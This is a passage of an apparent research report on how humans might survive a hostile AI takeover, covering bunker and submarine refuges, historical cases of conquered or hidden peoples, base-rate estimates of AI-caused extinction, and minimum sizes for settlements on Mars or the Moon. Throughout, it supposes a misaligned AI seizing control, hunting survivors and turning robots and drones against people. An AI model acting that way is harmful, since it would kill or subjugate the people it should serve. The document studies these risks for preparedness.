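Turchin and Green agree that most catastrophes would be too small or too large for refuges to matter. Using asteroids as an example, they assume that asteroids about 10 kilometres across are 30 times rarer than 1-kilometre ones, and that 100-kilometre ones are 30 times rarer again. If refuges help only against the middle size, they are unnecessary in about 97% of impacts, useful in about 3% and useless in about 0.1%. Asteroids may be a poor guide to AI, however, because larger asteroids are much rarer, and nobody knows whether takeovers by stronger AIs are rarer too.

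### Proposals for better refuges

Hanson imagined secret rooms deep in a mine, with ways to watch the surface and block the entrance. The people inside would be real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who might take turns staying there and spend the rest of their time practising their skills in a protected region.

Hanson also estimated how much such a refuge might help. In past wars, the chance that deaths exceed some number s has been roughly proportional to s^−0.41, so very large wars are rare but not extremely rare. Hanson assumed that this pattern continues for disasters far worse than any on record, and that some people are much harder to kill than others. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that fewer than L people remain is proportional to L^0.41. If a refuge lowered the number of people needed for recovery from 100 to 50, the chance of falling below that number would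 drop by about 25%, because 0.5^0.41 is about 0.75. If everyone were equally easy to kill, a disaster would almost never leave just a few people, and refuges would hardly matter.

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, proposed something closer to an underground village. It would house about 150 people, a common estimate of how many others a person can know well. The minimum, 80, came from one of the studies that Hanson had used. The village would always be occupied, so that nobody had to enter after a disaster had begun and perhaps bring in an infection. Members of the public would be chosen by lot, as for a jury, and serve for about a year each. The village would have gardens, fish tanks, supplies for at least a few decades and a small nuclear reactor that could run for 30 years without new fuel. To stop people from leaving too soon, Jebari suggested that opening the door might require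 a majority vote.

In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) treat complete independence from Earth's surface as the ideal. A refuge could achieve this underground, underwater or in space. Its food could be stored, grown, or made by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy than growing plants but may taste worse. An underground refuge would also have to get rid of its heat, for example into rock, groundwater or a glacier.

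Turchin and Green prefer submarines partly because the sea solves the heat problem. They suggest converting an American Ohio-class submarine by replacing its 24 missiles, which weigh 59 tonnes each, with 1,416 tonnes of supplies. At 5 kilograms per person per day, these would last a crew of 155 about five years. They think a submarine could go about that long without an overhaul in port, although the longest known stay underwater is only three months.

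A submarine cannot be a permanent home, so each one might have an uninhabited island in the far south, such as Kerguelen or South Georgia, with docks, stores and fertile ground. After the danger had passed, the crew would land there, start farming and use the submarine's reactor for electricity. Turchin and Green estimated a 1 to 10% chance that submarines would save humanity, depending on the catastrophe.

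### A danger that can search, wait and adapt

Most of these refuges are designed to last only until the danger is over. The smoke from a nuclear war would clear within years, and a pandemic usually fades as it runs out of people to infect. But an AI in control could search for a refuge, wait for the refuge's supplies to run out, or try something else if its first attempt failed.

Jebari proposes keeping the refuge's location a state secret, mainly to keep out desperate or infected people. Secrecy would do little good against an AI that had taken over the state and could read the construction contracts and the records of who had served there. Even a refuge missing from every record would give off heat. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops turn 1.5% of the light they receive into food, and lamps turn half their electricity into light, growing that food indoors takes about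 13 kilowatts per person, or 2 megawatts for 150 people. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so the refuge would have to get rid of some 6 megawatts of heat. This heat would be much easier to hide from looters than from an AI with satellites and plenty of time.

Submarines are harder to find, because navies design them to avoid detection and the ocean absorbs their heat. But an AI could wait much longer than five years. If a crew stayed underwater for that long after a nuclear winter, the world would be recovering when they surfaced, but after a full takeover the AI would have used the time to build more machines.

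The AI's ability to adapt also weakens the principle behind Jebari's proposal. Engineers protect a system with several independent barriers so that if one fails, the others still hold. This works well against accidents, but an AI that had found one refuge would be better able to find others like it, so a hundred refuges of the same design might fail for the same reason. Hanson's calculation has a similar weakness, since it relies on some people being much harder to kill than others, and an AI could devote extra effort to killing those people.

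### Where a refuge could still help

Refuges would be most useful if a takeover failed. Suppose a misaligned AI, or a war over who controls it, causes a pandemic or wrecks the food supply, and people then manage to shut the AI down. Nothing would then be hunting for survivors, so a refuge would have much the same value as it would after any other disaster. It would have to protect people only for the months or years of the struggle, which existing shelters and submarines might manage.

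A refuge against a pandemic can also be much larger than a bunker. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes research that treats China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. China isn't remote, which suggests that a refuge doesn't have to be. But both places had governments that could close borders and keep supplies moving. A region could do the same during a partial takeover only if people there still controlled its ports, police and power stations.

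Some AI attacks might also end on their own. Turchin and Green think no refuge could protect people from a malicious superintelligence, but that submarines in remote waters could outlast a computer virus with limited intelligence that turned robots and military drones against people. The attack would end when the machines ran out of power and nobody built new ones. Such an attack might last much longer as robots and factories become better at maintaining themselves.

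*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* is more optimistic about full takeovers, and argues that the right preparation depends on whom the AI is hostile to. If it has nothing against people and only wants their atoms, they should get as far away as possible, perhaps on a boat, since the ocean may be a low priority for an AI seeking materials. If it fears only people who might build a rival, everyone else can survive by being harmless, because "a god will not bother with killing ants". One commenter replies that people kill a lot of ants, and that survivors would have to be useful to the AI or take more effort to kill than they were worth. Another points out that pollution from the AI's rockets might kill people it had no wish to harm.

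Following the advice about the boat could gain people some time if the AI started on land, but would not protect them once its industry began to heat the sea. The advice about being harmless fits uncontacted peoples better than anyone in a bunker. Uncontacted peoples have no computers and no obvious way to threaten an AI, whereas a hidden reactor with 150 trained people beside it might look like the start of a resistance.

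### Cost and moral hazard

Jebari compares the cost of the underground village to that of an Ohio-class submarine, about $2 billion. For 150 people, that is roughly $13 million per person. Beckstead accepts that refuges would save few lives for the money, but notes they could still seem worthwhile to people who care greatly about future generations, because a refuge that prevented extinction would make all later lives possible.

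Turchin and Green estimate that equipping existing submarines to double as refuges, with more women in the crews and some seeds, books and tools, would cost between $1 million and $100 million. They estimate that converting an old submarine would cost about $1 billion, and a fleet of ten new ones about $100 billion.

Beckstead's three conditions give a way to weigh these sums. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a partial takeover that devastates the world, a 50% chance that people in a set of refuges would survive it, and a 1% chance that nobody else could then rebuild. The chance that the refuges would save humanity's future is 10% × 50% × 1%, or one in 2,000. If they cost $20 billion, spending that money on prevention would do more good if it lowered the chance of losing that future by more than 0.05 percentage points. Beckstead guesses that work on biosecurity,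 nuclear security and emergency food would do more good than refuges. Turchin and Green want the submarines but think that safer AI and international cooperation would be more effective. They also expect a completely new submarine refuge to take 10 to 30 years, which may be too long if Cotra's forecast of self-sufficient AI within a decade is right.

Another objection to private refuges is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they expect others to bear the consequences. If the rich and powerful think they can escape a disaster in a bunker, they may do less to prevent one. A few people decide how quickly to develop AI and how much to spend on safety, so even a handful of private shelters could do harm if they made those people less careful.

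No research on refuges has measured how strong this effect is. It might be weak among people who understood how little a bunker would protect them from a superintelligence, since they would have as much reason as anyone to prevent a takeover. The greater danger is that owners would trust their shelters too much. Jebari's plan avoids part of the problem because it would give places to members of the public by lottery, so nobody could buy a way out. But private money is easier to find. Turchin and Green suggest selling places on a submarine, which might pay for a refuge that no government would fund but would also give buyers the escape route that worries critics.

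## Historical cases of conquered, hidden and protected groups

People have often had to hide from a far stronger power, bargain with it or live by its permission. Their histories are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether a ruling AI would leave survivors alone and whether those survivors could change anything.

Only some of the comparisons below come from writers on AI. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares powerful AI with new species, inventions and governments, and the Existential Risk Observatory cites the Netherlands in 1940. The accounts of the Incas of Vilcabamba, the Maroons of Jamaica and the people of North Sentinel Island come from historians and journalists who weren't writing about AI, so applying those three cases to a takeover is this report's extrapolation.

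### Rates from species, inventions and governments

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one they want to predict. Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes that might include the arrival of superhuman AI, and measured how often extinction followed and what share of resources the newcomer took. The second measure is called "takeover", a broader use of the word than usual because it includes an AI that controls a large share of the world's resources and uses them for people's benefit.

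The table gives the average rates for extinction, or the nearest equivalent, over 50 years.

| Reference class | What the rate measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A much more capable species appears | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed deadly | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Cars, drugs and other products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
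| AI systems so far | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the first class, then to the last, and much less to the others. The estimate from the first class depends heavily on which species are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans reached their part of the world. But no other great ape is known to have caused an extinction, so the average is about 6% across the eight great ape species and about 0.1% across some 450 primate species. The human figure of about half is the most relevant if a superintelligence would resemble humans more than it would gorillas.

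How the animals fared also depended on how suddenly people arrived. In the Americas and Australia, humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80% of large animals, compared with 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI might become very powerful very quickly.

The figure for inventions comes from a formula. Suppose that n inventions might have ended humanity and none did. Starting from a standard assumption that favours neither safety nor danger, the estimated chance that the next one will is

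1 / (2n + 2)

One version of the calculation uses nine kinds of invention and gives a risk of 5%. But humanity's survival of all nine is weak evidence of low risk, because it rules out only very high risks. If each had carried a 40% risk, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all (0.6⁹).

Depending on how the classes are combined, the estimated chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. The estimated share of resources under AI control is far higher, at 5 to 60%, with averages between 16 and 26%. These estimates assume that superhuman AI is invented, whereas Greenblatt's estimate of about 25% for extinction assumes that a takeover has already happened, so they don't conflict. Freitas-Groff also suggests that AI confining people to Earth by force or manipulation could be ten times as likely as extinction.

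Freitas-Groff calls *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* rough, chose many of its weights by intuition, and intends its figures as a starting point to be adjusted in light of other arguments. In the online discussion of the document, Freitas-Groff reports that the work led to a lower estimate of extinction and a higher one of AI's importance, but still puts every probability above the document's rates. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the whole approach. It argues that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but that no comparable set of cases exists for existential risk from AI.

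Freitas-Groff left out the class that would be most useful for studying survivors, the disappearance of indigenous peoples. It would have used figures such as a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out. But many of those peoples merged into larger societies, which is not much like extinction. Without that class, the collection doesn't show how often small human groups outlast a stronger power, so we have to rely on individual cases.

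### The Netherlands, 1940

Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940 and bombed Rotterdam four days later. The Dutch army surrendered the next day. By the Existential Risk Observatory's figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about 0.01%. The same share of today's world population is about a million people.

The figure leaves out everyone who died elsewhere in the five days of fighting, but the share was below 0.1% even with them included. Germany did not need to kill more because the Dutch government and army could surrender on everyone's behalf, and most Dutch people could expect to live if they stopped fighting. People who believed that an AI would kill them anyway would have much less reason to give up.

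In the five years after the surrender, the occupiers murdered more than 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the country. A conqueror's behavior in the first few days can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do later. The occupation ended only because other countries defeated Germany, and after a full AI takeover there would be no countries left that could defeat the AI.

### Vilcabamba, 1537 to 1572

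In 1536 the Inca ruler Manco rebelled against the Spaniards who had occupied his capital, Cuzco. When his siege of the city failed, he withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of steep mountains and forest, and had the bridge into it destroyed. A Spanish force rebuilt the bridge within days and took the town of Vitcos, but Manco had already escaped into the forest. In 1539 a second expedition searched for over two months without finding him.

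The Spaniards then spent much of the 1540s fighting one another, which gave the Incas time. But Manco sheltered a few Spaniards from a defeated faction, and they murdered him in the hope of a pardon. Human survivors who took in the losing side of a war between AIs might run a similar risk.

For most of the next 25 years, Spain tried to buy the Incas out. Manco's son Sayri Tupac left Vilcabamba in 1557 in exchange for a rich estate. His brother Titu Cusi formally accepted Spanish rule in 1566 and admitted missionaries, but stayed in Vilcabamba. By then many Inca fighters could ride and use firearms well, which partly closed the technological gap that had helped Spain conquer them.

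It made little difference once Spain decided to conquer the remaining Inca state. After Inca loyalists killed an envoy, Viceroy Francisco de Toledo declared war in April 1572. An informer revealed the Incas' planned ambush, and Spanish troops and their Andean allies entered the town of Vilcabamba ten weeks after the declaration. The inhabitants had burned it and fled, probably hoping that the invaders would run short of supplies and leave, as they had in 1539. This time the invaders stayed for two months and sent out search parties. They caught the last Inca ruler, Tupac Amaru, in the jungle and executed him in Cuzco that September.

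The Inca state survived for 35 years, through two failed attempts to capture its ruler, then fell in a single season. For most of that time Spain was busy elsewhere or willing to negotiate, so the state's long survival was little evidence that it could withstand a serious attack.

### The Jamaican Maroons, 1739 and 1740

The Maroons were people who had escaped slavery, and their descendants, living in the mountains of Jamaica. By the 1730s they were fighting the British colony from both ends of the island. According to *After The Treaties*, a doctoral thesis on their history, the militia could not beat them because they fought from ambush in forests that gave them food and cover. Even when one of their main towns was captured, only two Maroons seem to have been killed and six taken prisoner, though earlier writers said hundreds had died. The war cost the colony more than £200,000 by some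 estimates of the time. Planters abandoned estates near the fighting, and the government feared that the Maroons would join forces with Spain.

In 1739 the British offered terms to Cudjoe, the most powerful Maroon leader. The governor at first refused to free people who had run away from their owners, but Cudjoe insisted, and the governor's council told its negotiators to settle for the best terms they could get. Quao, who led the Maroons in the east, got a worse deal the next year, because the British no longer had to fight on two fronts.

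Cudjoe's position was much weaker than it looked. Decades later he told the planter Edward Long that his people had been surrounded and starving when the offer came. *After The Treaties* points out that the colonists did not know this. If they had known, they might have kept fighting. Survivors could not count on an AI making the same mistake if it could watch their fields from the air and estimate how much food they had left.

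The treaty, transcribed in A Parcel of Ribbons' *Maroon War Settlement 1739*, gave the Maroons their freedom and 1,500 acres. In return, they had to help fight invaders, send back anyone who escaped from slavery in future, and "take, kill, suppress, or destroy" other rebels. Two white residents would live among them. They also had to cut and maintain wide roads from their town to the neighbouring parishes, which would make it easier for soldiers to reach them.

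The Maroons changed what a stronger power did and kept much of their independence for decades. But the treaty turned them against other people trying to escape, and it did not protect all of them permanently. In a second war, in 1795 and 1796, the colony brought in dogs from Cuba to hunt them, and afterward the government deported the people of Cudjoe's old town to Nova Scotia. The Maroons of Accompong, a nearby town that had stayed out of the revolt, still live there.

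### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel is a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal. Its people, probably no more than a few hundred, live by hunting and gathering and drive visitors away with bows and arrows. India could land troops there within a day, but it has reserved the island and 5 kilometres of sea around it for the islanders. A minister told parliament that India follows an "eyes-on and hands-off" policy, according to NDTV's *1 confrontational incident reported with Sentinelese in 10 years*.

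The islanders' hostility helps keep out fishermen and tourists, but it couldn't keep out a state. In 1880 a British expedition landed and carried off several islanders, some of whom fell ill and died in Port Blair, according to Outlook Business' *American Arrested for Trespassing on North Sentinel Island*. British colonisation wiped out neighbouring tribes, according to Survival International, quoted in The Quint's *Sentinelese in Shadows*. The group also warns that common diseases such as flu and measles could devastate the Sentinelese. These peoples were about equally unable to resist British or Indian rule, but the results were very different under each.

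When the Sentinelese killed the American missionary John Chau in 2018, India did not send a force to punish them. They do not survive by hiding, either. The Week's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025) reports that officials were considering counting them by their body heat, without landing. An AI could do the same with any group living in the open, and the group could not tell from the count whether the AI meant to protect it or remove it.

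This kind of protection depends on people far away, who can change their minds. An anthropologist who helped draft the policy told The Hindu that the islands' administration had the authority to make it official. The Sentinelese have no part in that decision and may not know about it.

### What decided the outcomes

Difficult terrain protected the Incas and the Maroons for decades by making pursuit slow and expensive, but it protected them less when their pursuers became more determined or found better methods. An AI's growing industry would probably also weaken the protection that terrain gives human survivors.

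The value of the land also mattered. Jamaica's planters made their money from sugar estates and could spare 1,500 acres in the mountains, especially since the war was keeping them from better land. India has little use for North Sentinel. An AI with a few factories might also have little use for remote land, but one that wanted to cover the planet with solar panels would have a use for almost any land.

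Outside help freed the Dutch, and the possibility of such help was enough to strengthen the Maroons' position. The nearest equivalent after an AI takeover would be a rival AI that could reach the survivors, as Spain could reach Jamaica from Cuba.

The ruler's wishes mattered in every case, and for the Sentinelese they mattered more than all other factors combined. The Sentinelese have never forced India to bargain and have nothing it needs. Survivors would be in much the same position if an AI had full control and could easily find and remove people. The Maroons are a better model for a partial takeover, in which pursuit still takes substantial resources and the AI has other enemies.

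These cases, like the genetic evidence on small populations, are biased toward groups that lasted, because groups that a conqueror destroyed in the first year often left no records.

### Where an AI would differ from a human conqueror

Human conquerors often have too few people of their own and rely on recruits, who may change sides. The Spaniards took Vilcabamba with the help of Cañari and Chachapoya troops and many sons of Spanish men and Inca noblewomen. In Jamaica, many Africans whom the militia took on its expeditions deserted to the Maroons. The colony also relied on guides who had left the Maroons, and the act confirming the 1739 treaty freed five of them. An AI could copy itself instead of recruiting, and copies might be less likely to change sides. It would be short of robots and electricity instead, but it could build more robots and power plants.

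Conquerors also usually want subjects, which gives them a reason to leave most of the defeated alive. Spain wanted labour, tribute and converts, Germany wanted the output of Dutch farms and factories, and Britain wanted the Maroons to catch runaway slaves. An AI might need people at first, but if robots could do all the work, that reason to keep people alive would disappear, much as the reason to keep working horses did when machines replaced them.

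The human cases also involved motives that people on both sides could understand. Spain could tempt an Inca prince with an estate because it knew what a prince would want. Cudjoe and the British could make a treaty because each had some idea of what the other would do if it failed. India's restraint draws on laws and on sympathy for a small people that wishes to be left alone. An AI trained on human writing might have acquired similar motives, which is one of Greenblatt's reasons for thinking it might spare people, but nobody can assume this. If it did want to protect survivors, it might do so more reliably than any human state. Spanish policy hardened when a new viceroy arrived, but an AI could keep the same goals, whether protective or hostile, for centuries.

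For a hidden group, the most important difference between an AI and past conquerors may be that machines do not need land, water and air fit for human life, so an AI would not have to preserve them. Every human conqueror has had to. The British could not have driven the Maroons out by making Jamaica too hot for people, because the British lived there too and needed the same rain and soil to grow sugar.

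Animals are a closer comparison on this point, because people regularly change places to suit themselves rather than the species already there. Freitas-Groff cites an average decline of 69% in wildlife populations tracked since 1970 and a projection that 16% of mammal species will die out within a century. Animal species have lost most of their numbers far more often than they have died out. But even the most destructive human industry has had to keep the planet livable for humans, and many animals survive in the same conditions.

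## Engineering studies of settlements beyond Earth

The mountains of Jamaica gave the Maroons air, water and soil, even though they couldn't use the colony's towns and ports. Settlers on the Moon or Mars would have to make their own air, purify their water and mix the soil they grew food in. If an AI took over Earth, shipments from people there would probably stop. A self-sufficient settlement, one that could survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth, could carry on. Any other would last only until its stores and equipment ran out.

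Nobody has built a settlement of either kind. Researchers' estimates of the minimum number of people one would need range from 22 to 44,000.

### Why the minimum numbers differ

Arguello, Hammer and colleagues (2023) simulated the crew of a mining base in *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* and arrived at the smallest number of the four studies. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked whether a group on Mars would have enough hours in the year to do all the work. The other two studies, *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) and *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014), are about starships. They are relevant because a starship, like a base cut off from Earth, gets no newcomers.

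| Study | Minimum | What it modelled | Time span | Supplies from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguello and colleagues | 22 | Stress, personality, skills and accidents | 28 years | Food every 78 weeks, sometimes with new settlers |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Births, deaths and inbreeding | 6,300 years | None, but the ship never runs short |
| Salotti | 110 | Hours of work | Indefinite | None after the start |
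| Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | Genetic health | About 150 years, or five generations | None |

The simulated base kept receiving food, so the figure of 22 doesn't show what would happen if supplies stopped. It is also unreliable even for a base that is resupplied. Arguello and colleagues ran each starting size five times and counted a base as stable if it never fell below ten people, or recovered within about 18 months when it did. Every size from 42 up passed, and so did 22, but 26 and 38 failed, which looks like chance. If each run had an 80% chance of success, for example, a given size would pass all five runs only about a third of the time.

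Marin and Beluffi's figure of 98 people is the starting crew for a ship with room for 500. In their simulation, women could have three children on average until the ship held 450 people, after which new pregnancies had to wait until somebody died. Relatives could not have children together, and 30% of the crew died in year 2500 of the voyage. About half the simulated voyages succeeded with a starting crew of 50, and all 100 succeeded with 98, though the true failure rate with 98 could still be as high as about 3%.

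The rules about births mattered more than the starting number of people. When Marin and Beluffi fixed the average at two children per woman, regardless of conditions on board, a crew of 150 died out after a tenth of the journey, and even a crew of 14,000 died out by about year 1,300. A real settlement would therefore need room to grow to several hundred people, who would have to be willing to follow strict rules about who has children and when.

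Smith's numbers are so much higher mainly because Smith wanted a population that would stay genetically healthy through at least one severe catastrophe, and accounted for mutation and the chance loss of gene variants, which Marin and Beluffi leave out. In a comment on Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014), Smith adds that healthy populations of wild vertebrates almost never fall below about 5,000. Smith considers 18,000 people ideal but recommends 40,000, roughly double, to provide a safety margin like the ones aircraft engineers use. Marin and Beluffi object that Smith multiplied statistics together instead of simulating many voyages. They also call their own figure of 98 a lower limit.

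These answers concern different requirements, and a settlement would have to meet all of them at once, but some would become urgent sooner than others. Inbreeding takes generations to do serious harm, while having too few people to repair the air system could kill everyone in a week. Settlers who had just lost contact with Earth would therefore face Salotti's question first, which is whether they had enough people to do the necessary work.

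Elon Musk's target is far larger than any of these minimums. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX will grant him a billion shares if the company reaches a series of stock-market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The condition, as Fortune quotes it, does not require the colony to be independent of Earth, so a city of a million that imported all its medicines could meet it.

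### Salotti's hours of work

Salotti considers a situation similar to the one after a takeover, in which a war on Earth, a quarrel or a change of government ends flights to an existing settlement on Mars. The settlers survive if they have enough time to do the necessary work.

Some work gets much easier when people share it. One machine can make oxygen for everybody, so 100 people don't need 100 times the labour of one. Picking fruit takes almost as long per person in a large group as in a small one. Salotti expresses this by dividing the hours a lone settler would need for each task by a "sharing factor", nᵅ, where n is the number of settlers and α is higher for tasks that people can share more easily. The settlement survives if

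r₁/n^α₁ + r₂/n^α₂ + … < H

Here r is the time a lone settler would need to spend on a task in one Martian year, and H is the working time available per person. In a group of 100, each person needs to spend a twenty-fifth of r on oxygen, where α is 0.7, and about a quarter of r on farming, where α is 0.3.

Salotti estimated r and α for 31 activities. The central estimates add up to these totals, in hours per Martian year (687 Earth days, or 16,487 hours).

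| Kind of work | A lone settler | Each of 110 settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Air, water, food and waste | 6,770 | 773 |
| Energy | 6,960 | 415 |
| Mining, metals, chemicals, clothes and other industry | 30,122 | 1,795 |
| Building and maintenance | 6,020 | 605 |
| Children, health, meals and social life | 8,820 | 3,192 |
| Total | 58,692 | 6,780 |

A lone settler who never slept would still need more than three years to do the work required each year. With 110 people, industry falls from half of the work to about a quarter, while raising children, health care and social life take up nearly half.

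To estimate the time available for work, Salotti allows ten hours in 24 for sleep, meals, washing and rest, which leaves 14 hours, or 58.3% of the day. Subtracting a quarter for children, old people and others who can't work fully leaves 43.75% of the Martian year, or 7,213 hours per person. By this measure, 110 settlers would have enough time for the necessary work, with about 430 hours each to spare.

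The paper, however, uses 31.25%, or 5,152 hours, which is three quarters of the 41.7% of the day that people spend sleeping, eating and resting. It should have taken three quarters of the remaining time, which is 43.75%. The estimates in the table would require about 250 people at 31.25% and 93 at 43.75%. Neither matches Salotti's result of 110, so it is safer to read that result as roughly 100 to 200 people.

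The sharing factors matter just as much, and Salotti estimated them by judgement. He set α at 0.6 for most industrial work, with a likely range from 0.45 to 0.75. At 0.45, each of 110 settlers would have to spend about twice as long on industry, and the minimum would rise from 93 to nearly 190.

A group this small would also have very few experts. Allowing for people who can't work fully, 110 settlers amount to about 82 workers, or fewer than three for each of the 31 activities. One accident might kill everybody who knew how to make a spacesuit. Salotti recognises that a small society could collapse for reasons like this, and suggests starting with large reserves and producing more than the minimum.

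The calculation also assumes a simple way of life. Everyone lives under one dome and grows plants in glass greenhouses lit by the Sun. They make iron, glass, ceramics, clothes and solar cells, but no computers or robots, because modern tools last only about ten years and the settlers couldn't replace them. Salotti admits making solar cells and spacesuits without such tools would be difficult, but assumes people would find a way. The assumption matters because settlers would need spacesuits to go outside and repair the greenhouses.

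The Moon would be harder to settle than Mars. Its nights last about two weeks, so crops might need lamps, and Salotti thinks 110 people could be too few there. Growing food under lamps takes roughly 13 kilowatts per person, so 110 people would use about 500 megawatt-hours in one night and would need either huge batteries or a reactor. Some high ground near the lunar poles gets sunlight for most of the year, which is one reason for building there. The Moon also has very little carbon and nitrogen, which plants need and the Martian air contains.

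### Air, water and food

The best-known attempt to seal people inside a working ecosystem is Biosphere 2, a glass complex covering 1.3 hectares in Arizona. In September 1991, eight people went in for two years. They grew most of their food but lost a lot of weight. Over the first 16 months, oxygen in the air fell from about 21% to about 14%, leaving them breathing as if they were at an altitude of 4,000 metres. The managers then pumped in oxygen from outside.

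Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The carbon dioxide they gave off should have made the problem obvious, but the building's bare concrete was absorbing much of it. The designers had planned for the soil and the plants but had not expected the concrete to absorb carbon dioxide.

Smaller systems with more machinery have done better. In 2017 and 2018, eight volunteers lived in shifts of four for a total of 370 days in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory at Beihang University in Beijing. The system recycled about 98% of the materials they used. But Lunar Palace 1 drew its electricity from outside and ran in Earth's gravity, and its builders could buy any part they needed. A year is also a short test for a system that would have to run indefinitely.

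Settlers on Mars would have one advantage over the crew of Biosphere 2, because they could replace losses with materials from the planet. If 110 people each used 28 litres of water a week and lost 2% of it, they would need about six tonnes of new water in a Martian year, which they could get by melting ice. They could make oxygen from water or from carbon dioxide in the air. NASA's Perseverance rover has tested the second method on Mars, where a small device made 122 grams of oxygen in all, about as much as one person uses in three and a half hours. The method works, and the remaining problems are mostly scale and reliability.

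Growing food in space is less advanced than recycling water. The International Space Station, occupied since 2000, now recovers about 98% of its crew's water, but apart from small amounts of experimentally grown salad, all their food still comes from Earth, on cargo ships that arrive several times a year. Arguello and colleagues put an astronaut's food at 10.5 kilograms a week, and note that nobody has yet shown how to grow food sustainably in low gravity. At that rate, 110 people would eat about 113 tonnes in a Martian year. This is roughly one load for Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing, so a small base could live on deliveries or build up a reserve of several years. A million people would need about 10,000 loads every Martian year, so they would have to grow their own food.

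### Children in low gravity

Even a settlement that can feed itself will die out if its people can't have healthy children. The Moon's gravity is about a sixth of Earth's, and Mars's is a little over a third. Researchers have grown mouse embryos for a few days on the space station, and rats have spent part of their pregnancies in orbit before giving birth on Earth. But no mammal is known to have grown from conception to adulthood in lunar or Martian gravity, so nobody can tell whether a child's bones, heart and sense of balance would develop normally in it.

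According to the review *Mars Colonization*, problems with reproduction could cause a settlement to fail. The review also cites the astronomer Chris Impey's estimate that a colony would need at least 5,000 people to survive long term. The simulations of small groups, by contrast, mostly assume normal fertility. Marin and Beluffi gave couples a 75% chance of pregnancy per year and allowed women about three children each when the ship had room. If low gravity caused a third of those children to die young, women would have an average of two surviving children each, and the population would stop growing.

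Radiation adds to the uncertainty. Arguello and colleagues cite a finding that settlers would exceed safe radiation limits after four years on Mars. Several metres of soil over the roof would prevent this, but people under it would get no daylight. Salotti suggests that they might prefer windows, even if these shortened their lives by three to five years. That may be a reasonable choice for adults, but it leaves open how radiation would affect pregnancy. Settlers would have to wait about 25 years to learn whether children born on Mars could have healthy children of their own.

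### Chips, medicines and spare parts

Food, air and water consist mostly of a few common elements, and people know simple ways to make or recycle them. A settlement needs large amounts of them, but they stay the same from year to year. It also needs an enormous variety of manufactured goods, in small amounts.

The World Health Organization lists more than 500 essential medicines. A base of 110 people might use only a few grams of some of them in a year, yet making each one requires its own ingredients, equipment and tests. Most expire within a few years, although some keep working for longer. Settlers could do without many of them, but a child with diabetes would need a constant supply of insulin.

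Chips are even harder to make because they depend on extremely pure silicon, hundreds of other materials, and machines with thousands of precise parts from specialised suppliers. Lee thought that even restarting Earth's chip factories without their workers could take decades, and a few thousand settlers would start with neither the factories nor the workers.

Settlers could bring a stockpile of spare parts, which would help more than one might expect. Suppose the machines that keep them alive contain 1,000 different parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year. About ten parts would fail each year, but nobody could predict which. The table gives the chance of never running out of any part, assuming the spares do not deteriorate in storage.

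| Spares for each part | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Practically none |
| 2 | 86% | Practically none |
| 3 | 99.6% | Practically none |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | 92% |

Three of everything would probably keep a base running for a decade, and six of everything for a century. But in real spares, seals harden, batteries lose their charge and electronics fail with age. Parts also tend to wear out at the same time in machines of the same age. A large stockpile could therefore give settlers decades to learn to make what they need, but they would have to succeed before the stores decayed.

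SpaceX's plans also depend on supplies from Earth. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus describes factories on the Moon that would build AI satellites from lunar material, using chips shipped from Earth. Such a factory would stop production soon after the chip shipments stopped.

Salotti proposes giving up chips altogether and rebuilding a modern society step by step over centuries. That might preserve the species, but people who could barely make a spacesuit would have little ability to challenge an AI on Earth.

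### What SpaceX and NASA plan, and what has flown

SpaceX aimed at Mars for most of its history, but in early February 2026 Musk announced that the company would put Mars aside and concentrate on the Moon, according to Wicho (2026) in *SpaceX aparca lo de ir a Marte para centrarse en la Luna*. TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, lists Musk's later dates, with astronauts on the Moon in two to three years, people on Mars within five, a permanent, self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten, and thousands of people reaching Mars in 10 to 12. Musk also hoped to take tens of thousands of people to the Moon within a decade, but admitted that this was a rather outrageous number when only a dozen or so had ever been there, according to Folk (2026) in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*.

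Robots are supposed to build the settlement before people arrive, according to Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, quoted in *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026). *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Musk told investors about the factories in August. Zimmerman adds that Musk wants a much bigger rocket than Starship for the heavy machinery, so the plan depends partly on a vehicle SpaceX has yet to build.

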